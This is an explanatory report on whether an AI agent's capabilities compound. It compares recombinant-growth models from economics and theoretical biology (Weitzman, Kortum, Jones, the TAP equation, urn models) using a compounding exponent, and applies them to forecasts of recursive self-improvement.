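# Does each new capability help an AI agent gain the next one faster?

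## What it means for capabilities to compound

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps by reading files, running code, browsing the web and responding to the results. Many agents are no more capable after a task than before it, but some keep what they learn. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) defines a self-evolving agent as one that makes lasting changes to its own parameters, context, tools or architecture in response to its experience. "Expanding agent" is a slightly wider term for any agent that adds skills, tools or knowledge, either by storing them while it runs or through further training.

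Developers use both routes. *EvoAgent* (2026), a paper on one such system, contrasts SEAgent, which updates the model itself by reinforcement learning on self-generated tasks, with Voyager, which leaves the model fixed and writes new skills to an external store. In either case, a capability is something the agent can do reliably and use as part of other tasks. The agent's stock, N, is the number of capabilities it has at a given time.

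Money compounds because interest earns interest. Some forecasters assume that AI capabilities compound in the same way, with each gain bringing the next one sooner.

### Three claims about a larger stock

People who make this assumption often run three claims together.

One way capabilities can compound is that a larger stock of them allows more combinations. A hundred capabilities make 4,950 pairs, and two hundred make 19,900. If groups of any size count, each new capability doubles the total, because every existing group can either include it or leave it out. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) likewise counts 2^N possible recipes from N ingredients.

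Capabilities can also compound in value, meaning that a new capability is worth more to an agent that already has many. For example, learning to write reports helps an agent more if it can already query databases and draw charts.

The last claim is that an agent gains new capabilities faster when it already has more of them. This report tests that claim, which neither of the other two implies. If an agent gains exactly ten capabilities a year, the number of possible pairs grows by more each year, and each gain may be worth more than the last. Its results at work may therefore improve faster and faster, even though it still gains only ten capabilities a year. Gains can also speed up while each one becomes less valuable. Someone who knows 5,000 words of a language picks up new ones from context more easily than a beginner does, although the new words are rarer and less useful than the early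 ones were. So a benchmark score that rises at an increasing rate is weak evidence that capabilities are arriving faster, since an increase in the value of each gain could produce the same curve.

### From more combinations to faster gains

To get from combinations to speed, the argument needs four premises:

1. Possible combinations multiply as the stock grows.
2. Enough of them are useful.
3. The agent can find the useful ones.
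4. What it finds becomes a component in its turn.

Nobody disputes the multiplication. Paul Romer, whose models put ideas at the centre of growth economics, works an example from chemistry in Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth*. Choose four of about a hundred elements and mix them in whole-number proportions from 1 to 10, with the smallest always 1. Romer gets about 330 billion recipes, which laboratories testing a thousand a day would need nearly a million years to work through. (The sum counts each recipe 24 times, once for every order in which one can list the four elements. Corrected, the task takes about 37,000 years, which hardly weakens the point.)

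It is less certain that the combinations are useful. Jones reports that when Romer presented such calculations at an early seminar, George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of the combinations weren't like chicken ice cream. Even if only a tiny share are useful, a huge space can still contain plenty of good recipes. But the argument depends mostly on whether the agent can reach them.

If the agent can run a thousand trials a year and one in a hundred succeeds, it gains ten capabilities a year. Doubling its stock of capabilities roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs, but the agent still gains ten a year if it runs the same number of trials with the same success rate. For a larger stock to speed things up, it has to improve the odds that a trial succeeds, for example by giving the agent better judgement about what to try, or reduce the resources each trial takes.

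Models that produce explosive growth tend to assume that the capacity to try combinations keeps up with the number of possible combinations. *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2014) begins with a simple version in which every pair of inventions has the same chance of combining in a given year, so the rate of invention rises with the square of the number of existing inventions. When that number doubles, four times as many pairs can combine each year, and the model sets no limit on the time inventors have to try them. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) places the limit on growth there, in the capacity to process ideas rather than the supply of them.

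A useful find may add little to the components available for building later ones. In his essay, Romer praises the coffee-shop lid that fits small, medium and large cups. The lid saves money every day, but it is hard to think of much that anyone could build out of it. Similarly, an agent that writes a script to get past one website's login page has solved a problem but added almost nothing to the parts it can combine. If most finds are like this, the agent's list of achievements grows while its set of working components stays about the same size.

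### A yardstick for the speed claim

Growth economists have an equation that turns the speed claim into a number:

dN/dt = cN^φ

Here dN/dt is the rate at which new capabilities arrive. The constant c depends on effort (the labour, computing power and trials spent on gaining new capabilities), which stays fixed. The compounding exponent φ measures how strongly the rate depends on the stock of existing capabilities.

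In every case, the agent starts with 100 capabilities and initially gains 10 a year, which determines the value of c for that case.

| φ | Gains per year once it holds 200 | Years from 100 to 200 | Years from 200 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | 15 | 60 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 14.1 | 8.3 | 11.7 |
| 1 | 20 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 40 | 5 | 2.5 |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before it. When φ is 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. When φ is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes 5 years, the next two take 2.5 and 1.25 years, and the infinite series adds up to 10 years. The equation therefore gives an infinite stock after 10 years, which is called finite-time blow-up. No real stock can become infinite, so some limit must slow the growth before then.

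The row for 0.5 causes the most confusion. At 200 capabilities, this agent gains 14 a year where it used to gain 10, so the larger stock has sped it up. Yet its second doubling takes longer than its first, and its growth rate has fallen from 10 percent a year to about 7. Whether each capability helps the next one come faster therefore depends on which of two thresholds is meant. The agent gains more new capabilities per year if φ is above 0, but its percentage growth rate rises only if φ is above 1. Evidence that an agent has passed the lower threshold is very little evidence that it has passed the higher one.

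When the exponent φ is below zero, each gain makes the next one harder. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, compares this to fishing in a pond stocked with 100 fish, where each catch leaves fewer to find. Economists call this effect fishing-out. Old discoveries also help people make new ones, which Jones calls "standing on shoulders". The exponent is the net result of the two effects, so old knowledge may still help when φ is negative, but fishing-out outweighs that help.

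Jones also offers a way to guess φ without data. We imagine that the stock doubles while everyone's behaviour stays the same, and ask whether the yearly addition doubles too. For a population it should, because twice as many people with the same habits have twice as many children, so φ is about 1. For a student who studies ten hours a week, the natural guess is that those hours add about as much skill to an expert as to a novice, which makes φ about 0. Several leading growth models of the early 1990s, including Romer's, in effect set φ at 1 for ideas, but Jones sees little intuition or evidence for that value.

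In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply the same measure to algorithmic efficiency in AI, which rises as the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls. They ask by what percentage the rate of improvement rises when efficiency rises by 1 percent and outside inputs do not change. If the answer is above 1 percent, they call it "self-sustaining acceleration". They do not assume that this exponent is constant, since it can stay above 1 while AI speeds up one part of the work and then drop when another part becomes the bottleneck, a pattern they call a "growth spurt". An exponent measured over two years of rapid progress is therefore weak evidence for a ten-year forecast.

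### Larger stock or more effort

All of this assumes fixed effort, but real effort is almost never fixed. Suppose φ is 0, so the stock of capabilities doesn't help the agent gain new ones, but its budget for trials grows at a continuous 10 percent a year. Starting from the same 100 capabilities and 10 gains a year, its stock doubles every 6.9 years, following the same curve as that of an agent with φ = 1 and a constant budget. Counting their capabilities would not distinguish the two agents, however long the record. If both budgets were then held constant, the stock of the agent with φ = 0 would grow linearly, while the other's would keep doubling every 6.9 years.

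Intermediate cases are just as hard to interpret. Jones shows that when effort grows at a steady rate n and φ is below 1, the stock eventually grows exponentially at the rate n/(1−φ). If effort grows at 5 percent and φ is 0.5, long-run growth is again 10 percent.

Between 1950 and 1993, the number of researchers in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States rose more than eightfold, while American income per person kept growing at close to the 1.8 percent a year it had averaged since 1870. If φ had been 1, growth would have been proportional to the number of researchers and should have risen sharply. The steady growth suggests that φ is below 1, which can't be inferred from the income data alone.

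AI complicates this accounting because a capable agent can do some of the research itself, so its work could count as either stock or effort. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the two by whether an input comes from outside. If a better agent gets more research out of the same people and chips, they attribute the gain to feedback from capability. Extra chips count as an outside input in their basic model, but a richer version adds a separate loop in which better AI earns more money and the money buys more chips. That loop may matter a great deal for how fast AI improves, but it can move only as fast as investment and construction allow, and it stops if the money runs out.

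### What counts as one capability

N depends on what counts as one capability. Booking a flight could be one capability or five (searching, comparing, filling in the form, paying and filing the receipt). *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveys 124 papers, most of them on agents that store and revise skills, and finds that the word "skill" refers to at least six different kinds of thing, including program code, written advice and small add-ons to a model's weights. The standard operations it lists include merging and splitting stored skills, either of which changes N without changing what the agent can do.

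The choice of unit doesn't affect φ as long as it stays consistent. If every skill is counted as two entries, for example, the stock and the yearly gains both double. But if the unit changes as the library grows, the measured trend is misleading. If an agent merges its entries more and more aggressively, its progress will seem to slow down.

Counting a different object can change the answer. Suppose an agent gains ten skills a year, so that φ is 0. Someone who counts working pairs of skills instead, roughly N², will measure a φ of 0.5 for the same agent. Someone who counts every possible group of skills will see the total multiply by 1,024 each year and report exponential growth, a φ of 1. Squaring the count can never move φ from one side of 1 to the other, but switching from skills to all their possible groups can. That switch is common in arguments from recombination.

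The size of ideas also complicates counting them, because the same productivity growth can come from a constant flow of large ideas or an exponentially growing flow of small ones. Jones compares two models in which productivity grows exponentially. In Samuel Kortum's 1997 model, each idea improves productivity by some percentage on average, so a constant flow is enough, for example 40,000 valuable new ideas in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. In Jones's own model, ideas are small, so the flow has to grow exponentially to give the same result. Summary measures of AI capability avoid counting items, but they have arbitrary scales of their own, and Cunningham and colleagues call such measurement "notoriously difficult".

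### From Schumpeter to AI forecasts

The idea that novelty comes from recombination is much older than AI. In Schumpeter's *The Theory of Economic Development* (English edition, 1934), development consists of "the carrying out of new combinations" of materials and forces, and "every process of development creates the prerequisites for the following". The second remark is close to the premise that each discovery becomes a component of later ones, though Schumpeter says nothing there about speed. Schumpeter also held that accumulation alone is not development, since adding any number of mail coaches will not produce a railway. Romer later supplied the arithmetic, writing that possibilities "do not merely add up; they multiply".

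The version about machines goes back to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it need not follow if returns diminish or some other input becomes a bottleneck. Current forecasts often fail to rule out these possibilities too. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes OpenAI's 2023 safety framework on an AI that "improves itself, which makes the system more capable of more improvements". That description requires only a φ above 0, while the runaway that the framework goes on to warn about requires a φ above 1.

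Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that people who expected each step of progress to take less time than the last should still expect this, even if data shortages slow every step. The strength of this forecast depends on the size of a step. If each step doubles the number of capabilities, steps get shorter only if φ exceeds 1, but if each step adds the same number, φ only has to exceed 0. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argues that AI's growing share of the company's research work implies "compounding acceleration" even if humans keep choosing the research directions. It says today's exponential trends could turn out to be S-curves, though Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely. The Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI improves AI but denies that a fast takeoff follows.

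These writers all accept that some feedback exists but disagree about how strong it is. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates frontier models, found that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean everything from any feedback at all to faster-than-exponential growth. Its researchers decided to drop the phrase as a technical term and estimate the strength of the feedback directly. Their rough calibration, published with Cunningham, puts the feedback currently below the self-sustaining threshold but rising.

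## Models in which every new item speeds up the next

The simplest model of accelerating recombination is the pairwise one, in which any two items are equally likely to combine in a given year. A stock of N items contains roughly N²/2 pairs, so new items arrive at the rate

dN/dt = μN²

The constant μ combines the yearly chance per pair with the factor of one half, and φ is 2. Solé and colleagues solve the equation exactly. Dividing both sides by N² turns the left side into the speed at which 1/N shrinks. That speed is the constant μ, so 1/N falls in a straight line from its starting value 1/N₀:

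1/N = 1/N₀ − μt

The line for 1/N reaches zero at t = 1/(μN₀), when N becomes infinite. This time equals the current stock divided by the current yearly gain, so an agent with 100 capabilities and a gain of 10 a year would get there in 10 years. For other values of φ above 1, the time is also divided by φ − 1, so the same agent would take 100 years if φ were 1.1.

Dates calculated this way have a poor record. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a curve of this shape to almost two thousand years of world population figures and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. But the population growth rate peaked in the 1960s and has fallen since. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, derive the same curve from the pairwise equation and point out that the date depends heavily on where the data end.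 Fitting the curve in Charlemagne's time, with figures up to the year 800, would have given a date 300 years ahead, while fitting it in Napoleon's time would have given one 30 years ahead.

### Combinations of any size

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what exists now. In 2018 he and three co-authors turned the idea into an equation, usually known as the TAP equation (for "theory of the adjacent possible"), in which any group of existing items may yield a new one:

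N(t+1) = N(t) + Σ αᵢ · C(N(t), i)

Here C(N, i) is the number of different groups of i items in a stock of N, and αᵢ is the share of those groups that produce something in one time step. The sum runs over every group size, and αᵢ normally falls as groups get larger, because five things are harder to join than two. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues use the equation to explain the Industrial Revolution in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*. They argue that the same process ran for at least 200,000 years and was bound to produce a very long period of slow change and then a sudden takeoff.

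*Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems* (2022) lets the items in the equation be molecules, species, tools or ideas, and *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the equation as an analogy for the abilities of AI models.

Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023) show in *The TAP equation* how fast the number of items can grow. They start with two items and assume that every group of two or more produces a new item at every step. The first pair adds a third item. Those three items form three pairs and one trio, which bring the total to seven. The next totals are 127 and about 10³⁸. Part of this growth is double counting, because the original pair yields another new item at every step. When they remove the repeats, the sequence still runs 2, 3, 6, 59 and then about 6 × 10¹⁷.

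### A worked example of the quiet phase

With more realistic success rates, the same process can look uneventful for a long time. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019) describes a random, continuous-time version in which each group of i items produces a new item at the rate Pαⁱ. In the paper's example, P is 1, α is 0.01 and there are 10 items at the start. The unit of time is arbitrary and could be a day or a century. On average, a single item gives rise to a new one (by modification, say) once in 100 units, a given pair once in 10,000 and a given trio once in a million.

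Adding up the rates for all groups gives a simple total:

rate of new items = P[(1+α)^N − 1]

The expected wait for the next item is 1 divided by this rate. Steel and colleagues calculate the expected time until the explosion by adding the expected waits at 10 items, 11 items, 12 items and so on without end. The waits shrink fast enough for the sum to be finite, which gives an expected time of 241.7 units, with a standard deviation of 12.3.

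| Items held | Expected wait for the next item | φ at that point | Expected time left before the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 1.05 | 241.7 |
| 30 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 137.6 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 46.7 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 10 | 0.005 |

About four-fifths of the expected time passes before the stock reaches 100. The third column, calculated from the same formula, gives φ, the percentage by which the rate rises when the stock rises by 1 percent. At first φ is barely above 1, because almost all new items come from modifying single items, which alone would produce ordinary exponential growth. The first doubling takes about 67 units of time and the second 61, a difference that someone measuring a real process could easily mistake for noise. The next four doublings take 52, 38, 19 and 4 units.

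Cortês and colleagues sharpen the contrast by having single items yield new ones at a rate of 0.01 per step and larger groups at only a millionth. The stock then grows exponentially for about 200 steps and explodes at around step 210, with essentially no warning in the earlier curve. A record of steady exponential growth therefore can't rule out a later explosion of this kind, but it isn't evidence for one either, since a process with no combinations at all would produce the same record.

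Steel and colleagues prove that the explosion is certain if no items disappear and groups of some size above one have any chance of success. Making every pair a million times less productive only delays it. The explosion also doesn't depend on very large groups. In simulations that allowed groups of at most four and treated 5,000 items as infinity, it still took only about 250 time units on average.

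Bellina and colleagues stress that a model with discrete steps never reaches infinity, because each step adds a finite number of items. Real agents also move in something like steps, since a skill takes time to build and test before anything else can use it. But steps do little to prevent explosive growth, since Cortês and colleagues' sequence passes 10³⁸ at its fourth step.

### When items disappear

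Steel and colleagues also let items disappear, as carriages and harness shops did after the car arrived, with each item having the same constant loss rate. With a loss rate of 0.01 per item and the other numbers as before, gains and losses start almost equal, at 0.105 and 0.1 items per unit of time. Seven of their ten simulated runs exploded and three fell to zero.

They prove that the process must end in one of these two ways, and that the expected time until it does is finite. The stock can't settle at a stable size because losses rise in proportion to it while gains rise faster. In the example, a stock of 100 items gains 1.7 and loses 1 per unit of time, while a stock of 1,000 gains about 21,000 and loses 10. A stock that survives its early period is therefore fairly safe, and a modest cut in losses makes early extinction rare. According to a bound that Steel and colleagues derive, halving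 the loss rate in the example would bring the chance of extinction below 0.1 percent.

Gains and losses don't stay balanced for long, even when the loss rate is chosen to balance them. Cortês and colleagues took a case that blows up after 85 steps without losses and set the loss rate within 0.02% of the value at which gains and losses cancel. It still blew up after 686 steps.

### When old items fall out of use

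Loss has a very different effect in the models of Solé and colleagues, who assume that each invention combines k earlier ones and that inventors use an item less as more inventions come after it. In one version, an item's weight is a^(−γ), where a is the number of inventions that have come after it. With γ = 0.5, an item followed by 100 inventions has a tenth of the weight of an item followed by one.

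Adding the weights over the whole stock gives a usable stock proportional to N^(1−γ). An invention needs k ingredients, each drawn from that usable stock, so the rate of invention is proportional to the usable stock multiplied by itself k times:

dN/dt ∝ N^(k(1−γ))

So φ = k(1−γ), and the model blows up only if k is greater than 1/(1−γ). For inventions that combine two earlier ones (k = 2), γ must be below 0.5. Each case in the following table starts with 100 items and 10 gains a year.

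| γ (with k = 2) | φ | Stock after 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 305 | 1,286 | 312,500 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 1 | 272 | 739 | 5,460 | 14,841 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 249 | 538 | 1,890 | 3,200 |

After ten years the highest stock is only about a fifth larger than the lowest. Distinguishing the three processes would require a long record or a very good estimate of how quickly old items fall out of use. Solé and colleagues fitted the model without ageing to recent American patent counts and got a blow-up date of 2027, but they warn that the choice of years matters greatly.

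In the other version of the model, an item's weight falls exponentially with its age a, as e^(−γa), so very old items drop out almost completely. The usable stock then levels off at 1/γ, however many items exist. With γ = 0.01, it is 63 when the total is 100 and very close to 100 when the total is 1,000. Once the usable stock stops growing, the rate of invention stops growing too, and the total grows linearly. Requiring more ingredients per invention changes the slope of that line but doesn't make it curve upwards. The early part of the curve still looks like the start of a blow-up, because few items are old yet.

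This kind of loss prevents an explosion because an item in Solé and colleagues' model ages each time a new invention arrives, so faster invention also means faster obsolescence. The losses in Steel and colleagues' model don't prevent one, because an item's chance of disappearing depends instead on how much time has passed.

Suppose a fixed percentage of the usable stock in the pairwise model goes out of date each year. The usable stock U then changes at the rate μU² − δU, where δ is the yearly rate of decay. With 100 usable items and a μ of 0.001, the stock explodes if δ is below 10 percent a year and dwindles if δ is above it, much as in Steel and colleagues' model.

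Both kinds of ageing can affect an AI agent. Its skills can age with calendar time, as when a website's owner redesigns a page and the agent's script for filling in the form stops working. They can also age as new skills are added. If the agent can consult only its 100 most recent skills when it plans a task, each new skill makes an old one unavailable. An agent with that limit would eventually follow Solé and colleagues' straight line, even if it kept every file it had written.

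### Counting new items per trial

All the models described so far measure progress per unit of time. A group of physicists and mathematicians has modelled the adjacent possible by counting attempts instead, and their results look quite different.

*The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) represents the space of possibilities as an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with ρ extra balls of the same colour. This reinforcement makes familiar things more likely to come up again. If the colour has never been drawn before, the person also adds ν + 1 balls in colours not yet in the urn. The paper calls this triggering, and it captures Kauffman's idea that each discovery brings further discoveries within reach.

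Loreto, Servedio and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamics on expanding spaces*, work out how D, the number of different colours seen, grows with the number of draws t. The chance that the next draw is new equals the number of balls in unseen colours divided by the number of all balls:

dD/dt = (N₀ + νD) / (N₀ + (ν+1)D + ρt)

N₀ is the number of balls at the start. A new colour adds ν to the unseen balls, because ν + 1 go in and the one just drawn no longer counts. Meanwhile every draw adds ρ familiar balls, whether or not it found anything. The outcome depends on which of the two numbers is larger:

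- If ρ is larger, D eventually grows as t^(ν/ρ), which is slower than in proportion to t.
- If ν is larger, D grows in proportion to t, and a constant share of draws, (ν−ρ)/(ν+1), is new.
- If they are equal, D grows as t/log t, which falls just short of proportional growth.

With ν = 1 and ρ = 2, for instance, 10,000 draws produce about 100 different colours, and a million draws produce about 1,000. The chance that a draw gives a new colour falls from 1 in 200 after 10,000 draws to 1 in 2,000 after a million, even though every discovery adds new colours to the urn.

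Growth slower than the number of draws is called Heaps' law and is common in real data. Tria and colleagues found it in the words in texts, the songs people play online, edits to Wikipedia pages and the tags people attach to files and bookmarks. In *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties*, Santoro, Petri and Tria (2025) fitted the urn model to seven data sets and found that reinforcement was stronger than triggering in all of them. For software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, they obtained ν = 22 and ρ = 29.

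The compounding exponent, φ, can be calculated from these figures. If the number of draws per year is fixed, φ is 1 − ρ/ν when reinforcement is stronger than triggering, and 0 when triggering is stronger. For the GitHub projects, φ is about −0.3. For a large collection of English books, for which Santoro and colleagues fitted ν = 9 and ρ = 19, it is about −1.1.

No choice of urn parameters can raise φ above 0, because each draw yields at most one new colour. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Time-Dependent Urn Models reproduce the full spectrum of novelties discovery*, tried to overcome this limit by increasing the number of new colours each discovery adds as discoveries accumulate, as recombination would suggest. D still grew no faster than the number of draws, and in some runs discovery stopped because reinforcement had become dominant early on.

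Counting combinations of items doesn't remove the limit on how fast new ones can appear either. In *The dynamics of higher-order novelties*, Di Bona, Bellina and colleagues (2023) counted the first appearances of pairs and trios of consecutive items, such as two words in a row. The rate of new pairs falls more slowly than the rate of new words, but each step in a sequence still adds at most one new pair.

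Discovery in the urn can therefore speed up over time only if the number of draws per year rises. If extra effort doubled the total number of draws every year, the number of different projects would double about every 16 months under the values fitted to GitHub.

The data sets are an imperfect guide to an agent that is trying to learn. People who replay a favourite song may not be looking for a new one, so part of the slowdown reflects what people enjoy. An agent told to look for new skills could repeat itself much less. This might move it from the first case to the second, where discoveries per trial hold steady, but its larger stock of skills still wouldn't make it discover new ones faster.

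### What an agent would need in order to accelerate

The urn and explosive models both start from Kauffman's adjacent possible, and in both, each discovery opens up others. Their results differ because they allow different numbers of trials. In the pairwise model, every pair of items gets one trial a year, so the number of trials a year rises from 45 with 10 items to 499,500 with 1,000, with no extra resources required.

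The TAP equation needs a very large number of trials. When Steel and colleagues' example reaches 1,000 items, a typical new item combines about ten old ones, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten items from 1,000. Each of those groups has to be tried in every unit of time. Chemical mixtures come closer to this, since huge numbers of molecules collide on their own. An AI agent has to use computing power for each trial. It can run copies of itself in parallel, but they use computing power too, which counts as more effort. Cortês and colleagues suggest a version of the equation in which the number of inventors limits how many inventions people can test, but they leave it for later work.

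Agents can meet some of the other assumptions. A stored program can call other stored programs, so new skills can serve as components of later ones. Files don't wear out, and an agent with a good search tool can reach its oldest skill as easily as its newest, which would keep γ low. Agents also routinely combine more than two skills in one task. These features would make φ high in Solé and colleagues' model, but only if the number of trials also grew with the stock of skills.

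For an agent with a fixed budget to follow the pairwise equation, the number of capabilities it gains per unit of budget must quadruple each time its stock of capabilities doubles. Going from 10 capabilities to 1,000 would take a 10,000-fold increase. If one trial in a hundred succeeds at the start, better judgement about what to try can raise the success rate at most 100-fold. The other factor of 100 would have to come from trials that use less of the budget or yield several capabilities at once.

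## Models in which search costs or weak finds slow growth

An inventor usually has to build something to find out whether two ideas work together. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* repeats Martin Weitzman's example of Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials before finding one that worked as a light-bulb filament. Weitzman's model in *Recombinant Growth* includes a cost for each trial, which the pairwise and TAP equations leave out.

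### Paying for every test

Each period in Weitzman's model begins with a stock of ideas. Pairing each idea added in the last period with every other idea in the stock creates a batch of untested pairs. Researchers spend resources testing these pairs. Some work and join the stock as new ideas, which can then be paired with others.

The essay works through a case with 100 ideas at the start, in which 1 percent of pairs work. If researchers test every new pair, and we drop fractions of an idea, the stock grows like this:

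| Period | Ideas at the start | Untested pairs | Pairs that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 6 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 |

Now suppose that each test costs $1 million and each period lasts a year. If the United States spent its entire 2020 output of $21 trillion on research, it could test 21 million pairs a year. That would be enough through period 5, when testing everything would cost about 7.5 percent of output. In period 6, testing everything would cost $153 trillion.

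From then on, the number of untested pairs no longer affects how many ideas researchers find. With the budget fixed at $21 trillion, they find 210,000 a year, so the stock grows from 17,591 to 227,591 and then to 437,591. If testing were free, it would have grown to 1.5 million and then to about 12 billion. The backlog of pairs keeps growing, but the compounding exponent φ has dropped to 0.

Weitzman's economy still grows exponentially in the long run, because new ideas raise output and a constant share of output goes back into research. Existing ideas therefore help produce new ones by increasing the research budget.

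Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, rewrite the model in continuous time, which makes it easier to see how little a large stock helps. With N for the stock and S for the research budget, their equation is

dN/dt = S/Φ(N)

where Φ(N) is the cost of one new idea. Spending more on a pair raises its chance of success, with diminishing returns. Each new idea creates about N new pairs, so researchers who work through pairs as they appear need only one in N to succeed, and they can spread their money more thinly as N grows.

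Suppose that spending x dollars on a pair gives it an x/(100 + x) chance of producing a new idea. A new idea then costs $200 when the stock is 2, $111 when it is 10 and $101 when it is 100, and it never costs less than $100. A budget of $1,000 a year buys 5 ideas a year at first and 9.9 once the stock reaches 100, but it never buys 10. Having more pairs helps only because researchers can spend less on each one, and adding more pairs helps very little once the stock reaches 100.

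Weitzman's result assumes that even the first cent spent on a pair improves its odds of success at a limited rate, as Privileggi (2010) spells out in *On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models*. If the chance of success instead rose with the square root of spending, the first cent would raise the odds very sharply. The cost of a new idea would then fall in proportion to 1/N, making φ equal to 1. With a cube root, φ would be 2 and the model would blow up. The result therefore depends heavily on how much researchers can learn about a candidate with very little spending. An agent that has to run code to check a combination faces a minimum cost per check, which favours Weitzman's result.

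Weitzman also found that growth can stop if the odds of combining ideas successfully fall steadily as ideas accumulate, and can become infinite if the odds rise steadily. Tsur and Zemel show that even with constant odds, an economy that starts with too little capital may stagnate because it never finds enough research worth paying for.

### When only the best find counts

Weitzman's pairs either work or fail. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), an early version of the 1997 model, instead treats each idea as a random draw with some quality, and people use only the best one found so far for each product. For example, a light bulb is worth having mainly because it is better than a candle, and someone who already has a good bulb gains nothing from a worse one.

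The second idea has a 1/2 chance of being better than the first, the third has a 1/3 chance of being better than both, and the Kth has a 1/K chance of being the best so far. Jones compares this to weather records, where the chance that the next day is the hottest yet is about 1/K after K days of measurements. Jones proves that the rule holds, apart from random variation, for any continuous distribution of quality.

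The expected number of improvements after K draws is the sum of these chances, which is close to 0.58 plus the natural logarithm of K. An agent that each year tests 1,000 ways of doing one task can expect to improve on its best method about 7.5 times in the first year, 0.7 times in the second, 0.1 times in the tenth and 0.01 times in the hundredth. If effort stays fixed, the rate of improvement falls in inverse proportion to the time already spent.

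In Kortum's model, old ideas never help researchers find new ones. They only make it harder for a new idea to be an improvement, so fishing-out is the only effect old ideas have. Kortum left out any help from old ideas to keep the model simple, and says he doesn't believe it is unimportant.

How much each improvement is worth depends on how quality varies among ideas. In a thin-tailed distribution, very good ideas are extremely rare. If quality follows a normal distribution, about one idea in six is more than one standard deviation above average, but fewer than one in three million is more than five above. In a fat-tailed distribution, the chance of finding a better idea falls more slowly as quality rises. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which an idea beats a quality of x with probability x^(−β). With β = 2, one idea in 25 beats a quality of 5, and one in 100 beats a quality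 of 10.

Kortum proves that the average percentage improvement stays constant as the best idea gets better only if the quality of new ideas follows a Pareto distribution. Steady exponential growth therefore needs a fat-tailed distribution, so that improvements stay large, and an exponentially growing number of draws from it, so that they keep occurring. The quality of the best idea after K draws grows as K^(1/β), where β is the Pareto exponent. If K grows by 4 percent a year and β is 2, quality grows by 2 percent a year.

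If an agent makes a fixed number of draws per year, its progress slows even when the distribution of quality has a fat tail. For β = 2, doubling the best quality takes four times as many total draws. An agent that reaches some level after one year reaches twice that level after 4 years, four times after 16 and eight times after 64. If quality is the stock, φ is 1 − β, which is −1 here. The real value of φ may be much lower. Kortum reports that econometric estimates of 1/β are generally below 0.1, which means that doubling all past research raises productivity by less than about 7 percent. But with parameters in that range, industrial research accounts for only 10 to 20 percent of observed productivity growth in his model.

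Jones finds one kind of distribution that would give exponential growth from a constant flow of draws. In it, the chance that an idea beats a quality x falls only as fast as 1/log x, so one idea in 10 beats a quality of 22,000 and one in 20 beats 485 million. Jones treats it as a mathematical illustration, since it implies far more inequality between firms than anyone observes.

### Many recipes with a thin tail

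Jones adds Weitzman's combinations of ideas to Kortum's search model. N ingredients make 2^N possible recipes, each recipe's quality is a separate random draw, and only the best recipe matters. The number of recipes grows so fast that steady growth no longer requires a fat-tailed distribution of quality.

With 10 ingredients there are 1,024 recipes, and with 20 there are 1,048,576. If quality follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, which has a thin tail, the expected quality of the best recipe is 7.5 with 10 ingredients and 14.4 with 20. Doubling the number of ingredients therefore gives about a thousand times as many recipes but only roughly doubles the best result. The number of recipes grows exponentially with the number of ingredients, but recipes also become exponentially rarer as quality rises, so the best result grows roughly in proportion to the number of ingredients.

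The result is sensitive to the shape of the tail. The following table shows the typical best result relative to the best of 1,000 tests:

| Distribution of quality | Best of 10,000 | Best of 100,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gompertz (very thin tail) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Normal | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Exponential | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Lognormal (log of quality has a standard deviation of 1) | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
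| Pareto with β = 2 (fat tail) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |

The last column roughly corresponds to going from 10 ingredients to 20 and testing every recipe. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, the best result also grows exponentially for the normal and exponential distributions. It grows faster than exponentially for the lognormal and the Pareto, and only linearly for the Gompertz, which demographers use to model lifespans.

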